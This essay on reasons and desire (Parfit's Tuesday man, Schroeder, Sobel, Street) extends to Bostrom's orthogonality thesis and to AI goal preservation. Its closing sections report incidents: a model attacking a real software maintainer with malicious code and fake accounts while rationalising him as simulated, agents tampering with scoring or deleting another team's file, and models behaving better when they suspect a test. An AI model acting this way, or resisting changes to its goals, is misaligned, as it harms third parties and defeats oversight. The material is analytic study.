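More information won't change the mind of Parfit's man. He already knows that Tuesday's operation will hurt far more, that he is the one it will hurt, and that "Tuesday" is only a name in a conventional calendar. He could also picture the operation in perfect detail and still not care. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick observed that people often foresee a future pain without feeling anything about it in advance. A vivid picture would probably make most of them care, but Sidgwick thought it might not work for everyone.

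His preferences on Sunday are not inconsistent either. He ranks all his prospects by how much they will hurt on days other than Tuesday, and this ranking is never circular. But his preferences change during the week. Say the operation is booked for Wednesday with anaesthetic, and he pays £20 to have it on Tuesday without any. On Tuesday morning he is horrified and pays another £20 to move it back, so he has spent £40 and has the same appointment he started with.

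If he reasoned well about means and ends, he would try to avoid this waste. But if he could make the Tuesday booking impossible to cancel, he would also do that, because on Sunday it is the best way to get what he wants, and this better planning would only make his agony more certain.

Parfit concluded that the fault lies in the preference itself. The man prefers agony to a mild ache because the agony will be on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it. Parfit used "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which comes in degrees. He applied it to people's preferences *among* pains and pleasures, but not to simple likes and dislikes. Someone who loves cold showers or can't bear the sound of squeaking chalk isn't making a mistake.

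Nobody is like the Tuesday man, but Parfit thought some common attitudes resemble his. Many people care less about a pain the further off it is. One of Parfit's characters has a cruder form of this attitude. He cares half as much about anything more than a year away, so he would choose three weeks of pain in thirteen months' time over two weeks of pain in eleven. Another gives generously when a flood hits people within a mile of his home, but nothing when it hits people a quarter of a mile further away.

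A follower of Hume can call the Tuesday man peculiar and unlucky but not irrational, since Hume said it was not contrary to reason to prefer what one admits to be one's lesser good. Parfit's example can't force a Humean to give up this view, but it makes the view harder to accept, because the man harms only himself and would beg for help when Tuesday came.

### Is it incoherent to leave out Tuesdays?

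Some philosophers who base reasons on desires would rather not accept that conclusion. Michael Smith argued that the Tuesday man draws an arbitrary distinction, and that his desires would be more coherent and unified without it. *Examples of irrational desires* (2007), a philosophy blog post, similarly argues that the preference is ad hoc and fails to treat like cases alike. If this is right, the man can find his mistake by making his desires fit together better, without anyone telling him what is worth wanting.

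Parfit replied that this assumes the answer. As *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) quotes him, a preference draws an arbitrary distinction when no fact about the two things gives us any reason to prefer one to the other. To call the distinction between Tuesdays and other days arbitrary, Smith must already think that a pain's being on a Tuesday is no reason to care about it less. He must also think that a pain's being milder is a reason to prefer it, because otherwise the ordinary preference for milder pain would be arbitrary too.

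Parfit seems right about this. A mother who cares about all children, but much more about her own, has an exception in her desires, as the Tuesday man does. Her concerns would be more uniform without it, but few people would say that coherence requires her to drop it. We treat her exception differently because we think, on grounds other than uniformity, that a child's being hers matters and a pain's being on a Tuesday doesn't.

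### The agony argument

In *Rationality and Reasons* (2001), Parfit contrasts desire-based theories with what he calls value-based theories, which are objectivist in the sense used here. On a value-based theory, the facts that make an aim worth achieving give a person reason both to pursue it and to want it. The two kinds of theory usually support the same actions, because most people want things that are in some way worth having. Parfit thought this overlap explained how so many philosophers and economists could be wrong about where reasons come from.

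To separate the theories, he needed a case in which someone's desires leave out something that plainly matters. In *On What Matters* (2011) he used agony:

1. Everyone has a reason now to want to avoid future agony.
2. On a desire-based theory, a person's reasons depend on the desires she has now, or would have now after ideal deliberation.
3. Someone could deliberate ideally and still have no desire now to avoid some future agony.
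4. On a desire-based theory, that person would have no reason to avoid it.
5. So desire-based theories are false.

Step 3 is possible even though a sensation nobody minded would not be agony, because it requires only that the person not mind yet. On Sunday, the Tuesday man doesn't care that he will mind very much on Tuesday.

Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, explains why this case is harder for desire-based theorists than the usual one about morality. Many of them will accept that a thoroughly selfish man has no reason to be kind, but it is much harder to accept that a man has no reason to avoid his own agony. Williams came close to accepting this in the case of the man who needs medicine.

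### The man who turns on radios

Parfit's case concerns a missing desire, whereas the American philosopher Warren Quinn described a desire that seems to justify nothing. In *Putting Rationality in Its Place* (1993), Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he can find. Holton mentioned this man as a hard case for the Humean theory of motivation, but Quinn invented him to make a point about normative reasons.

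This man has a desire by the broad modern definition. If desires as such give people reasons, he has some reason, however slight, to cross the room and turn on the radio. Quinn thought he has none. In Quinn's view, the man's urge explains what he does but doesn't justify it, because a desire can make an action sensible only when the person sees something good in what he wants.

Desire-based theorists can answer that they meant a different sort of desire. On Sinhababu's account, ordinary desires direct people's attention and bring them pleasure or disappointment, and the radio man feels nothing of the kind. If he loved the moment when a radio comes on, or fretted about the silent ones, turning them on would make more sense. An objectivist will agree, but will say that the pleasure or relief then gives him a reason, and that the urge still adds nothing. Quinn could also ask why adding dispositions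 to notice and to fret should justify anything if the original disposition didn't.

Objectivists also have difficulty explaining ordinary tastes. Someone who prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla has a reason to order chocolate, yet the flavours themselves seem to give nobody a reason to prefer one. Parfit and T. M. Scanlon say that the reason comes from the pleasure of eating it. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, examines their proposals and concludes that nobody yet has a plausible rival to the view that desires ground such reasons. Part of the difficulty is that Parfit himself thought that a sensation is pleasant only if the person likes it, and that we have no reasons to like one sensation rather than another. It is hard to see how such a liking differs much from a desire.

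### Ronnie, Bradley and the nutritious car

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), gave the desire-based theory what is probably its most careful modern defence. In his opening example, the fact that there will be dancing at a party is a reason to go for Ronnie, who loves to dance, but not for Bradley, who can't stand it. Schroeder proposes that all reasons work this way, so that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote the object of one of their desires.

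On this account, Ronnie's reason is the dancing, and his desire to dance is a background condition for the dancing to count as a reason. As on Williams's view, he can think about the party without thinking about his own mind.

One of the two standard objections Schroeder named is that the theory gives people too few reasons. If Katie needs help, that seems to be a reason for anyone to help her, including people who don't care about her. Schroeder answers that some actions may promote the object of *any* desire a person could have. Everyone would then have a reason to do them, whatever they desired, though the reason would still depend on having desires. The reason needn't be weak, because Schroeder thinks a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, not on the strength of the desire behind it.

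This strategy is ingenious, but it depends on showing that helping Katie would serve every possible desire. That is hard to show for a man who wants only to be left alone with his stamps. Sobel reviewed the book and did not think Schroeder had shown that everyone has strong reasons to be moral.

The theory does better with the Tuesday man, though not for quite the right reason. An hour of agony on Tuesday will leave him exhausted on Wednesday, and he cares about Wednesdays. So he has a reason to choose Monday, and Schroeder's view of weight would allow it to be strong. But this reason depends on the agony spoiling his Wednesday, and most people would think he had a reason to avoid the agony even if he woke on Wednesday feeling perfectly well.

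The other objection is that the theory gives people too many reasons. Your car contains a lot of iron, a nutrient you need. This helps to explain why eating your car would promote something you want, so on Schroeder's theory you have a reason to eat it. Schroeder accepts this. He says it sounds absurd because, when someone says there is a reason to do something, we assume she means a reason worth considering. Once she explains that the reason is the iron, and admits that broken teeth and a perforated stomach massively outweigh it, her claim seems pointless rather than absurd.

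That explanation works well for the car, where we can see what the tiny reason is, but less well for the radio man. We know what his supposed reason would be, and nothing outweighs it if he has the afternoon free, but it still doesn't look like a reason. Schroeder has to say, as other Humeans do, that a bare urge isn't a desire.

His theory also needs an account of promotion, and he suggests that an action promotes a desire's object if it makes that object more likely than it would be if the person did nothing. Suppose Ronnie wants to dance, and there is about to be a dance in his living room and another next door. He will certainly get to dance whether he stays on the sofa or goes out. But staying on the sofa is doing nothing, so it can't make dancing more likely than doing nothing would. The account therefore implies that the dance at home gives him no reason to stay, which is plainly wrong.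 Sharadin (2014), in *Problems for pure probabilism about promotion (and a disjunctive alternative)*, sets out the general form of such cases, which Jeff Behrends and Joshua DiPaolo had discovered.

Sharadin's remedy is to add that an action can also promote a desire by bringing the world closer to what the person wants. If Julie has three bars of chocolate and wants six, a fourth bar helps. DiPaolo and Behrends (2015), in *Reason to Promotion Inferences*, reply that people who want six bars usually also want more than they have, and that this other desire explains why they would want a fourth. If Julie needs exactly six for a recipe and can't get more than four, it is not obvious that she has any reason to buy one. Desire-based theorists have yet to agree on a repair, but this problem concerns the details of their theory, while the agony argument challenges its foundation.

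### A reason on loan from Tuesday

Sobel accepts the first step of the agony argument, that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony, and tries to show that a desire-based theorist can accept it too. When Tuesday comes, Parfit's man will want the pain to stop more than he wants anything else, and Parfit doesn't dispute that, on a desire-based theory, he will then have a reason to make it stop. Sobel adds his Reasons Transfer Principle, which holds that if a person will later have a reason to get something, she has a reason now to help make that happen. So on Sunday the man already has a reason to book Monday, whether or not he cares on Sunday about Tuesday's pain.

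The principle is close to what Nagel said about tomorrow's milk, but Sobel uses it to defend subjectivism. It requires people to take account of whatever they will want, but not to want anything in particular. The Tuesday man's reason still comes in the end from a dislike that he has for no reason.

Parfit denied that desire-based theorists could say this, because the theories he was attacking count only present desires. Sobel thinks Parfit had Williams's view in mind. If a reason must be able to explain what someone does, then a desire he won't have until Tuesday can't give him a reason on Sunday. But Sobel says the best desire-based theories have already given up that requirement, for much the same reason that Schroeder's Nate, who loves surprise parties, was a problem for Williams. If Parfit insists that a theory that counts future desires isn't "subjectivist", Sobel is willing to give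 up the word.

One objection Sobel considers is that if future desires count now, it seems past ones should too. A boy of five may want to drive a fire engine when he is fifty, but have no interest in fire engines by then. Sobel answers that the principle only passes on reasons a person will have later. If the man of fifty has no reason to drive a fire engine, the principle passes none on to the boy.

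A deeper objection comes from Nagel. Sobel says that the man on Sunday should heed the wishes he will have on Tuesday, so he must explain why the man needn't also heed his neighbour's wishes. Sobel answers that the man on Tuesday is the same person and the neighbour isn't, and that a theory of someone's reasons should consider all of that person's concerns. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend on a view about what persons are. Parfit was unlikely to be satisfied by it, since he spent a good part of *Reasons and Persons* arguing that personal identity matters less than we think.

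Sobel mentions but sets aside the most awkward case, that of a kind man who knows that he will become vicious and want to torture people. By the transfer principle, he has a reason now to help his later self get what he wants, which is hard to believe. Limiting the principle to future desires that a person's present values don't oppose would avoid this result, but it would also imply that a man who thinks he deserves to suffer on Tuesday, and wants to, has no reason to avoid his agony. Parfit would say that he has one. Sobel admits that such cases need more discussion.

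The principle also has a consequence that desire-based theorists may not want to accept. Much of the appeal of their view was that it made reasons easy to connect with action, since a person's reasons lay in what already moved her. Under the principle, the Tuesday man has a reason that nothing in him responds to on Sunday. Like the reasons Parfit believed in, it might fail to move him however well he understood it.

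### Indy, who doesn't suffer on Tuesdays

Sharon Street defends Parfit's Tuesday man. She thinks a person's reasons depend on her own values and what follows from them, so an eccentric whose values are perfectly coherent has the reasons those values give him. In *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she argues that Parfit's character seems irrational mainly because we haven't imagined him in enough detail. Richard Yetter Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two ways she fills in the details.

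In one version of the case, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self plots to make him suffer on Tuesday, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, which is how he came to pay the dentist's office twice. Street thinks he is effectively at war with himself, which makes it unclear whether his fault on Sunday is irrationality or something more like cruelty to someone else.

On the other reading of Parfit's example, the man is indifferent to Tuesday pains even while he has them. Street calls this character Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. On Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He notices it but doesn't suffer from it, so he no longer seems irrational when he books his operations for Tuesday.

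Chappell objects that Indy has stopped being an example of the preference Parfit described. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday from the fact that pain had stopped bothering him. His preference follows a real difference in what his days are like, and the name of the day has nothing to do with it. Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice between two sessions on a machine that produces experiences:

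- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering, and makes him believe that it is Wednesday so that his detachment doesn't protect him.
- On Wednesday, it gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is sane, but he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he is indifferent to Tuesday suffering in Parfit's sense and looks as irrational as ever.

This seems a good objection to using Indy against Parfit, who said explicitly that his man minds pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. Street could still answer that she never needed Indy to be the same man. Her point may be that we can't picture anyone who really suffers, knows that he will, and has no concern about it beforehand, so we should put little trust in our confident verdict on him. But people do come close to this. Twenty-year-old smokers, and people who agree in March to give a speech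 in November, know roughly how they will feel later and are not much troubled by it now.

### Convincing him, and moving him

Parfit complained that philosophers had confused whether something is a reason with whether it can move anyone. An objectivist who keeps the two apart can accept the Humean theory of motivation. She can say that the Tuesday man has every reason to choose Monday but won't do it until he has a desire to avoid Tuesday's agony. Sobel takes nearly the reverse position. He traces all reasons back to desires but allows that on Sunday the man may have a reason that none of his present desires would lead him to act on.

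Objectivists and Humeans about motivation conflict only over how the man might change. Parfit thought that the most important practical reasons are reasons for *having* desires. Suppose someone persuades the man on Sunday that a pain's being on a Tuesday is no reason to discount it. He begins to dread the operation, rings the dentist and takes the Monday appointment. An objectivist will say that he saw a reason to care and came to care because of it, which would mean that thinking had given him a new concern. Sinhababu would look for an older desire behind the change, perhaps a wish not to be ridiculous. The man might also accept the whole argument and still keep his Tuesday appointment.

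## The paperclip maximiser and whether a machine's goals can be reasoned out

Parfit's Tuesday man can plan his week well and still choose agony. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Bostrom (2012) used him in an argument about machines. Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it were clever enough, it would use up the iron ore and then find ways to make paperclips out of everything else, including people, even though it had nothing against them. It would resemble Hume's man who prefers the destruction of the world to a scratched finger, but it would also have the power to destroy the world.

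If reasoning can give an agent new final goals, a paperclip maximiser might reason its way to a different goal. If it can't, the people who build the machine have to give it the right goal themselves, because its intelligence won't correct a mistake in that goal.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent could, in principle, have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is final goals, nearly every point on the graph represents a possible agent.

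He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. This leaves out much of what Plato or Kant meant by reason, which makes the thesis easier to defend. The thesis is compatible with Parfit's view that the Tuesday man is irrational, since it requires only that such a man could be intelligent. Even if some moral facts move everyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan superbly and still lack whatever else that understanding takes.

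The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system can't store very complicated goals, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay clever for long. The thesis is also only about what is possible, so it doesn't imply that engineers could easily give a machine whatever goal they liked, or that most clever machines would have bad goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes the modest practical point that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good.

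### If Hume is wrong

Bostrom brings in Hume to block an objection. A sufficiently intelligent machine, someone might say, would come to have true beliefs about what is good, and those beliefs would necessarily motivate it. The Humean theory of motivation denies that beliefs can do this alone. But he doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, and he describes three ways in which it could be true even if the Humean theory is false:

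1. The machine's beliefs about the good might move it, but a strong enough standing desire for paperclips could override them.
2. A machine might be as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring the kind of belief that motivates by itself.
3. A machine might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire, and its makers might still be able to point it at any goal.

The first is hard to reject. Most opponents of Hume say that a moral belief can move people, not that it always outweighs their other motives. Kant thought that people who know their duty often fail to do it. The thesis would be harder to defend if Socrates was right in the *Protagoras* that nobody acts against knowledge of the good, but few philosophers now agree with him.

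The second depends on what understanding morality involves. A machine that predicts human behaviour well must know which acts people call wrong, but this is knowledge about people, and the machine could have it without judging anything wrong itself. The third is the least convincing. Intelligence in this sense includes skill at prediction, and a state that tracks what will happen and changes with the evidence is much like a belief. The machine could still lack anything like a human desire, though, and that may be enough for the third to hold.

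### Knowing what is right and caring about it

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have argued that people can ask whether their goals are sensible, so a superintelligence, a machine that far surpasses human beings intellectually, should be able to do so too. It should then notice that making paperclips is not worth destroying the world. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* reports that they reject the orthogonality thesis only for the sense of "intelligence" needed to argue that a machine out of human control would threaten everybody.

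Other philosophers suspect that learning and ethics are connected. Steve Petersen has argued that a superintelligence with complicated goals would have to learn them, and so reason about them. Peter Railton suggests that the capacity to respond to evidence and the capacity to respond to what matters ethically may develop together. If so, engineers couldn't easily remove the second without damaging the first. He claims only that a superintelligence might be moral by default, not that it must be. Part of his evidence is the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, but that support looks weaker now because later studies found that psychopaths judge moral questions much as other people do.

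Dung also mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported the Nazis. This is poor evidence that intelligence brings moral insight. Many of the scientists who left Germany were Jewish and needed no special insight to see what was wrong with the regime. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who had both won Nobel prizes in physics, supported Hitler enthusiastically.

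Dung's main reply is that these arguments may show that a superintelligence would be good at moral reasoning, but the orthogonality thesis is about what it would want. It might give the best answers to "What ought I to do?" and write excellent papers on ethics, yet not want to do what it ought. It could also reconsider its goal of making paperclips, but it would have no motive to change it, because it would then make fewer of them.

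The first half of this reply is good, but the second assumes that reasoning can't make an agent care about something unless it serves the agent's existing goals, which Hume's opponents deny. On Darwall's account, Roberta began to care about the textile workers simply by learning of their suffering. If reasoning can change people in that way, then showing that the machine has no instrumental reason to care about human beings doesn't show that it would never come to care. Dung sees that his argument depends on this assumption, and says that it works if only what contributes to the machine's existing goals can motivate it. That condition is close to Sinhababu's principle "Desire Out? Desire In!", which Sinhababu defends only for human beings.

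Bostrom claims only that such a machine is possible. Someone who thinks Roberta reasoned her way to a new concern can accept that a machine might be built differently. To refute the thesis, they would have to show that nothing could be very good at prediction and planning without also being open to gaining new concerns through reasoning. Korsgaard, who derives norms from what it is to be an agent, could call the paperclip machine a defective agent, but it could still use up the planet.

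People do seem to change their final goals, so Dung has to explain why machines wouldn't. He suggests that the real final goals of human beings may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This keeps human beings comparable to machines only by counting fewer human goals as final. A man who gives up ambition for the sake of his friends seems to have changed something he wanted for its own sake, even though his basic drives are the same. Dung's better suggestion is that human beings and machines may differ, so that intelligence and goals are independent in machines even if they aren't in us. How independent they are in a given machine would then depend on how people build it.

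### An argument from moral realism

Olle Häggström constructed an argument that does not need the machine to have any prior interest in morality:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. People can know them, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

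Step 1 is moral realism and step 3 is judgement internalism. Dung reports that 65 per cent of the metaethics specialists who answered the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards realism, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer will accept both, because realists are more likely than others to be externalists.

The conclusion is weaker than it seems, since the motivation might be faint and the desire for paperclips strong. The conditional forms of internalism might not apply to a machine, since it may be neither rational in their sense nor psychologically normal. Dung sets these points aside and grants the strongest form of internalism, on which the judgement always motivates. Even this, he argues, is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A strong internalist says that the amoralist, who talks well about right and wrong but doesn't care, isn't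 really judging anything wrong. She would have to say the same about a machine that announced that killing is wrong and went on turning people into paperclips, which Dung calls "not comforting."

Häggström's defenders could answer that such a machine would be ignorant of something human beings know, and so by definition would not be a superintelligence. But the machine could have every true sentence about ethics and every skill of argument, and lack only the caring that turns these into moral judgement. If caring is part of knowledge, as Plato made a concern for the good part of reason, we can no longer assume that a machine will acquire all knowledge just by getting better at planning.

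### Whether intelligence can work without values

Francis Heylighen thinks it is unrealistic to separate intelligence from goals. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), he argues that an intelligent agent can't examine everything that might happen. A game of chess has about 30 possible moves at each turn and about 60 turns, which gives some 30<sup>60</sup>, or 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, sequences of moves. Outside chess, the possibilities have no such limit. Computer scientists call this the frame problem, and an agent can escape it only by ignoring nearly everything.

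Heylighen argues that animals know what to ignore because evolution gave them values. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry without having to think about poison. In his view, language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn what usually matters from human writing and absorb the writers' values along with their knowledge. He says a language model asked to design the most productive paperclip factory possible will never suggest human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in the texts it learned from makes that a plausible next step.

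Heylighen is right that a working intelligence needs some sense of what is relevant, but what is relevant depends on the goal. The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, with winning as its only goal, and it came to look mainly at promising moves, which served that goal very well. Heylighen can reply that chess is a closed world with fixed rules, and that nobody could learn this way which of the endless facts about a real factory matter. That may be so, but it would show only that a single-minded machine is hard to build, not that the thesis is false.

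The values an intelligence carries need not be good. Heylighen himself says that natural selection promotes selfishness and the pursuit of dominance. He is more hopeful about language models because, he says, the texts they learn from rarely contain plans for crimes. But crime novels, military histories and hackers' manuals contain many such plans, and a model that has learned to continue any text can continue those too.

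### Why a machine might keep its goal

An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps that goal. Bostrom concludes that agents with many different final goals will have a reason to stop anyone from changing those goals, and calls this "goal-content integrity". Dung gives the example of a footballer who wants his team to win. If his goal changed, he might join the other side, so the change would be bad by the standard of what he wants now.

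*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* describes a system that scores every outcome and chooses the action it expects to score highest. If the system can predict that an action would change how it scores outcomes, it won't choose that action, because afterwards it would no longer pursue the outcomes it now scores highly.

Bostrom allows exceptions. A machine might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it had done so, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might change its goals because other agents care what they are, or drop part of a goal that takes up more storage than it is worth. Or it might already have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. Such a machine could change many of its goals by reasoning, but a Humean would say that it was still acting on the desire it started with.

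Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. Suppose a machine's goal on Monday is to make paperclips, and its owners will change that goal to making staples overnight unless it locks a file. It leaves the file unlocked, makes all the paperclips it can on Monday, and makes staples on Tuesday. They would say it never failed to take the means to a goal it had at the time. Instrumental rationality requires an agent to take suitable means to its ends. Whether to keep an end is a question about which ends there is reason to have, and people who argue from the orthogonality thesis exclude that question from their definition of intelligence.

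An obvious objection is that on Monday locking the file was a means to having more paperclips on Tuesday. Southan and colleagues answer that by the time the paperclips go unmade, the machine no longer has the goal of making them, so it hasn't failed at anything it is trying to do. They are right if the machine wanted to make paperclips only for as long as it cared about them. But if it wanted there to be as many paperclips as possible, ever, it neglected a means to that goal while it still had it. Similarly, a father who expects to become a gambler may put his daughter's school fees in an account he can't touch. This is a sensible means to his present end, even if his future self would disagree.

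Their argument is stronger against a machine that drops its goal immediately. If the instrumental norm requires only coherence, the machine can satisfy it by giving up paperclips on Monday, as Ruth could by ceasing to want cleaner air. But Bostrom was trying to predict what machines will do. A system that scores every action by the number of paperclips it leads to will lock the file, whether or not leaving it open would have been irrational. Other systems might not, and Bostrom admits that human beings often let their goals drift.

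### What it takes to promote a goal

These predictions also rely on the idea that an action can "promote" a goal, an idea that caused trouble for Schroeder's theory of reasons. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines it in connection with another of Bostrom's claims, that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of physical resources.

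Schroeder asked whether an action makes a goal more likely than doing nothing would, a test that failed in the case of Ronnie and his two dances. Comparing the action with not doing it also fails. In one of Sharadin's examples, Artie wants a job and will get it if he writes to the department head or the dean, but not if he writes to the college president. If he doesn't write to the head, he will write to the dean. So writing to the head guarantees that he gets the job, but makes it no more likely than not writing to the head would.

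Sharadin's solution is to compare one action with another. Doing X *rather than Y* promotes a goal G when

P(G | X) > P(G | Y).

Writing to the head promotes Artie's goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean. On this account, the claim that acquiring vast resources promotes almost any goal is incomplete until someone states the alternative. Sharadin argues that neither this account nor its rival, which defines promotion as bringing the world closer to the goal, supports the frightening conclusion.

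The comparison also helps with goal preservation, which isn't Sharadin's subject. If a machine keeps its goal of making paperclips rather than switching to staples, a future full of paperclips is more likely. Keeping the goal may make no difference if the alternative is handing the work to an equally capable copy with the same goal. And if the machine can get wire only from suppliers who insist that it value honesty for its own sake, keeping its goal unchanged may leave it with fewer paperclips. So a machine that wants paperclips has a reason to resist some changes to its goals and to welcome others.

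### How today's systems get their aims

Developers don't write a final goal into a language model's code. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, they run a program that makes the model predict the next word in billions of texts and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the model, whenever it predicts badly. Heylighen thinks that a model gets most of its knowledge, along with its implicit values, from this stage.

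Developers then use reinforcement learning, which makes a kind of response more likely when it earns a high score. The score may come from people who rate the answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests. Dung thinks something like the orthogonality thesis holds here, because developers can train a system to excel under almost any way of scoring. Some systems meant to learn a video game learned to move in circles forever because that collected points. He adds that nobody yet knows whether training on just any score could produce the wide abilities of a superintelligence.

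It is less clear that the score becomes the system's goal, as Dung supposes. Natural selection favoured animals that left descendants, and it produced animals that like sweet fruit. Hume longs for the fruit because he thinks it delicious, and he may never think about descendants. Training may likewise leave a model with goals that usually went along with a high score but are distinct from it.

Some developers also use written principles. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has published a long document that it calls a constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from the model and gives reasons for much of it. During training, a program adjusts the weights so that the model's responses fit the document better, and this could presumably instil a bad principle with bad reasons just as well. So although the method looks like reasoning with a machine about its goals,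 its success would prove no more than the rousing speech to Owen Wingrave would have. To find out whether the reasons make a difference, one could train similar models on the same principles, with good reasons for some and poor reasons for others, and see whether the good reasons have more effect.

A model can also respond to an argument during a conversation, which is closer to what Plato or Kant had in mind. But as Heylighen points out, the weights of current models do not change after training. Any effect the argument has lasts only while the model can refer to the conversation.

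### A model that answered one way and acted another

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, the company's usual safeguards against hacking were off, and in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted.

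During the attack the model had described the maintainer as a simulated character. If it really believed this, it made a mistake of fact, which even Hume thought reasoning could correct. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation with no internet connection. They inserted as many as 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, all suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model carry on with its task or asked it about the situation.

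After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. Yet with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every observed run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed the gap clearly.

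These results don't show that the models acted against their own better judgement, as Leontius did, because the answers and the attacks came from separate runs. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about harm, so in many of them the model may have made no judgement to act against. Kennett and Fine said much the same of the brain-damaged patient EVR. Also, the researchers' questions were about harm and the rules of the test, and a person can agree that an act will harm someone without judging that she ought not to do it.

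A Humean will say that the model learned the facts about the maintainer but had no concern for him, or less concern for him than for finishing its task. This explains why the added facts made so little difference, but it doesn't so easily explain the model's excuses. Järviniemi and colleagues found that the model often gave bad arguments for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that his project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, which plenty of human programmers have. All the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that he was simulated, and they call this motivated reasoning. A system that was wholly indifferent to real people would have no use for the conclusion that they weren't real. But training may have made the model likely to produce such arguments even if it had no concern for people.

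The explicit ban had far more effect than the facts. One could take this to mean that training had taught the model to obey instructions better than to care about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest, more cautiously, that training may carry over well to direct questions and less well to long, difficult tasks. Under either explanation, we still don't know whether a model could come to care about the maintainer by reasoning about him, because the experiment supplied information and an order but no argument.

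### Comparing models that cheat

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8 per cent, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, to 62.8 per cent, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries the agent should respect. In one run, an agent supposed to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

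This spread suggests that today's methods can produce capable systems that behave very differently. It doesn't test the orthogonality thesis, because the models differ in ability as well as in training. A weaker model may cheat because it can't do the task honestly, or behave well because it hasn't noticed the loophole. If the more capable models cheated less, Railton could say that ethical sensitivity had grown with intelligence, and Bostrom could say that their makers had trained them harder against cheating.

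The low scores are also hard to interpret, because a model that behaves well when it suspects a test may have good aims or may have learned what testers reward. Järviniemi and colleagues found that models which suspected a test of their conduct generally did not attack, and they left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it too often recognised them as simulations.

A fairer experiment would train copies of a single model towards different aims and check that they remained equally good at prediction and planning. If they did, that would be strong evidence that systems of this kind can have the same abilities but different aims. To learn whether reasoning can change a machine's aims, the experimenters would then have to give one of the copies an argument against its trained aim and watch what it did when nothing in its input suggested that anyone was checking.
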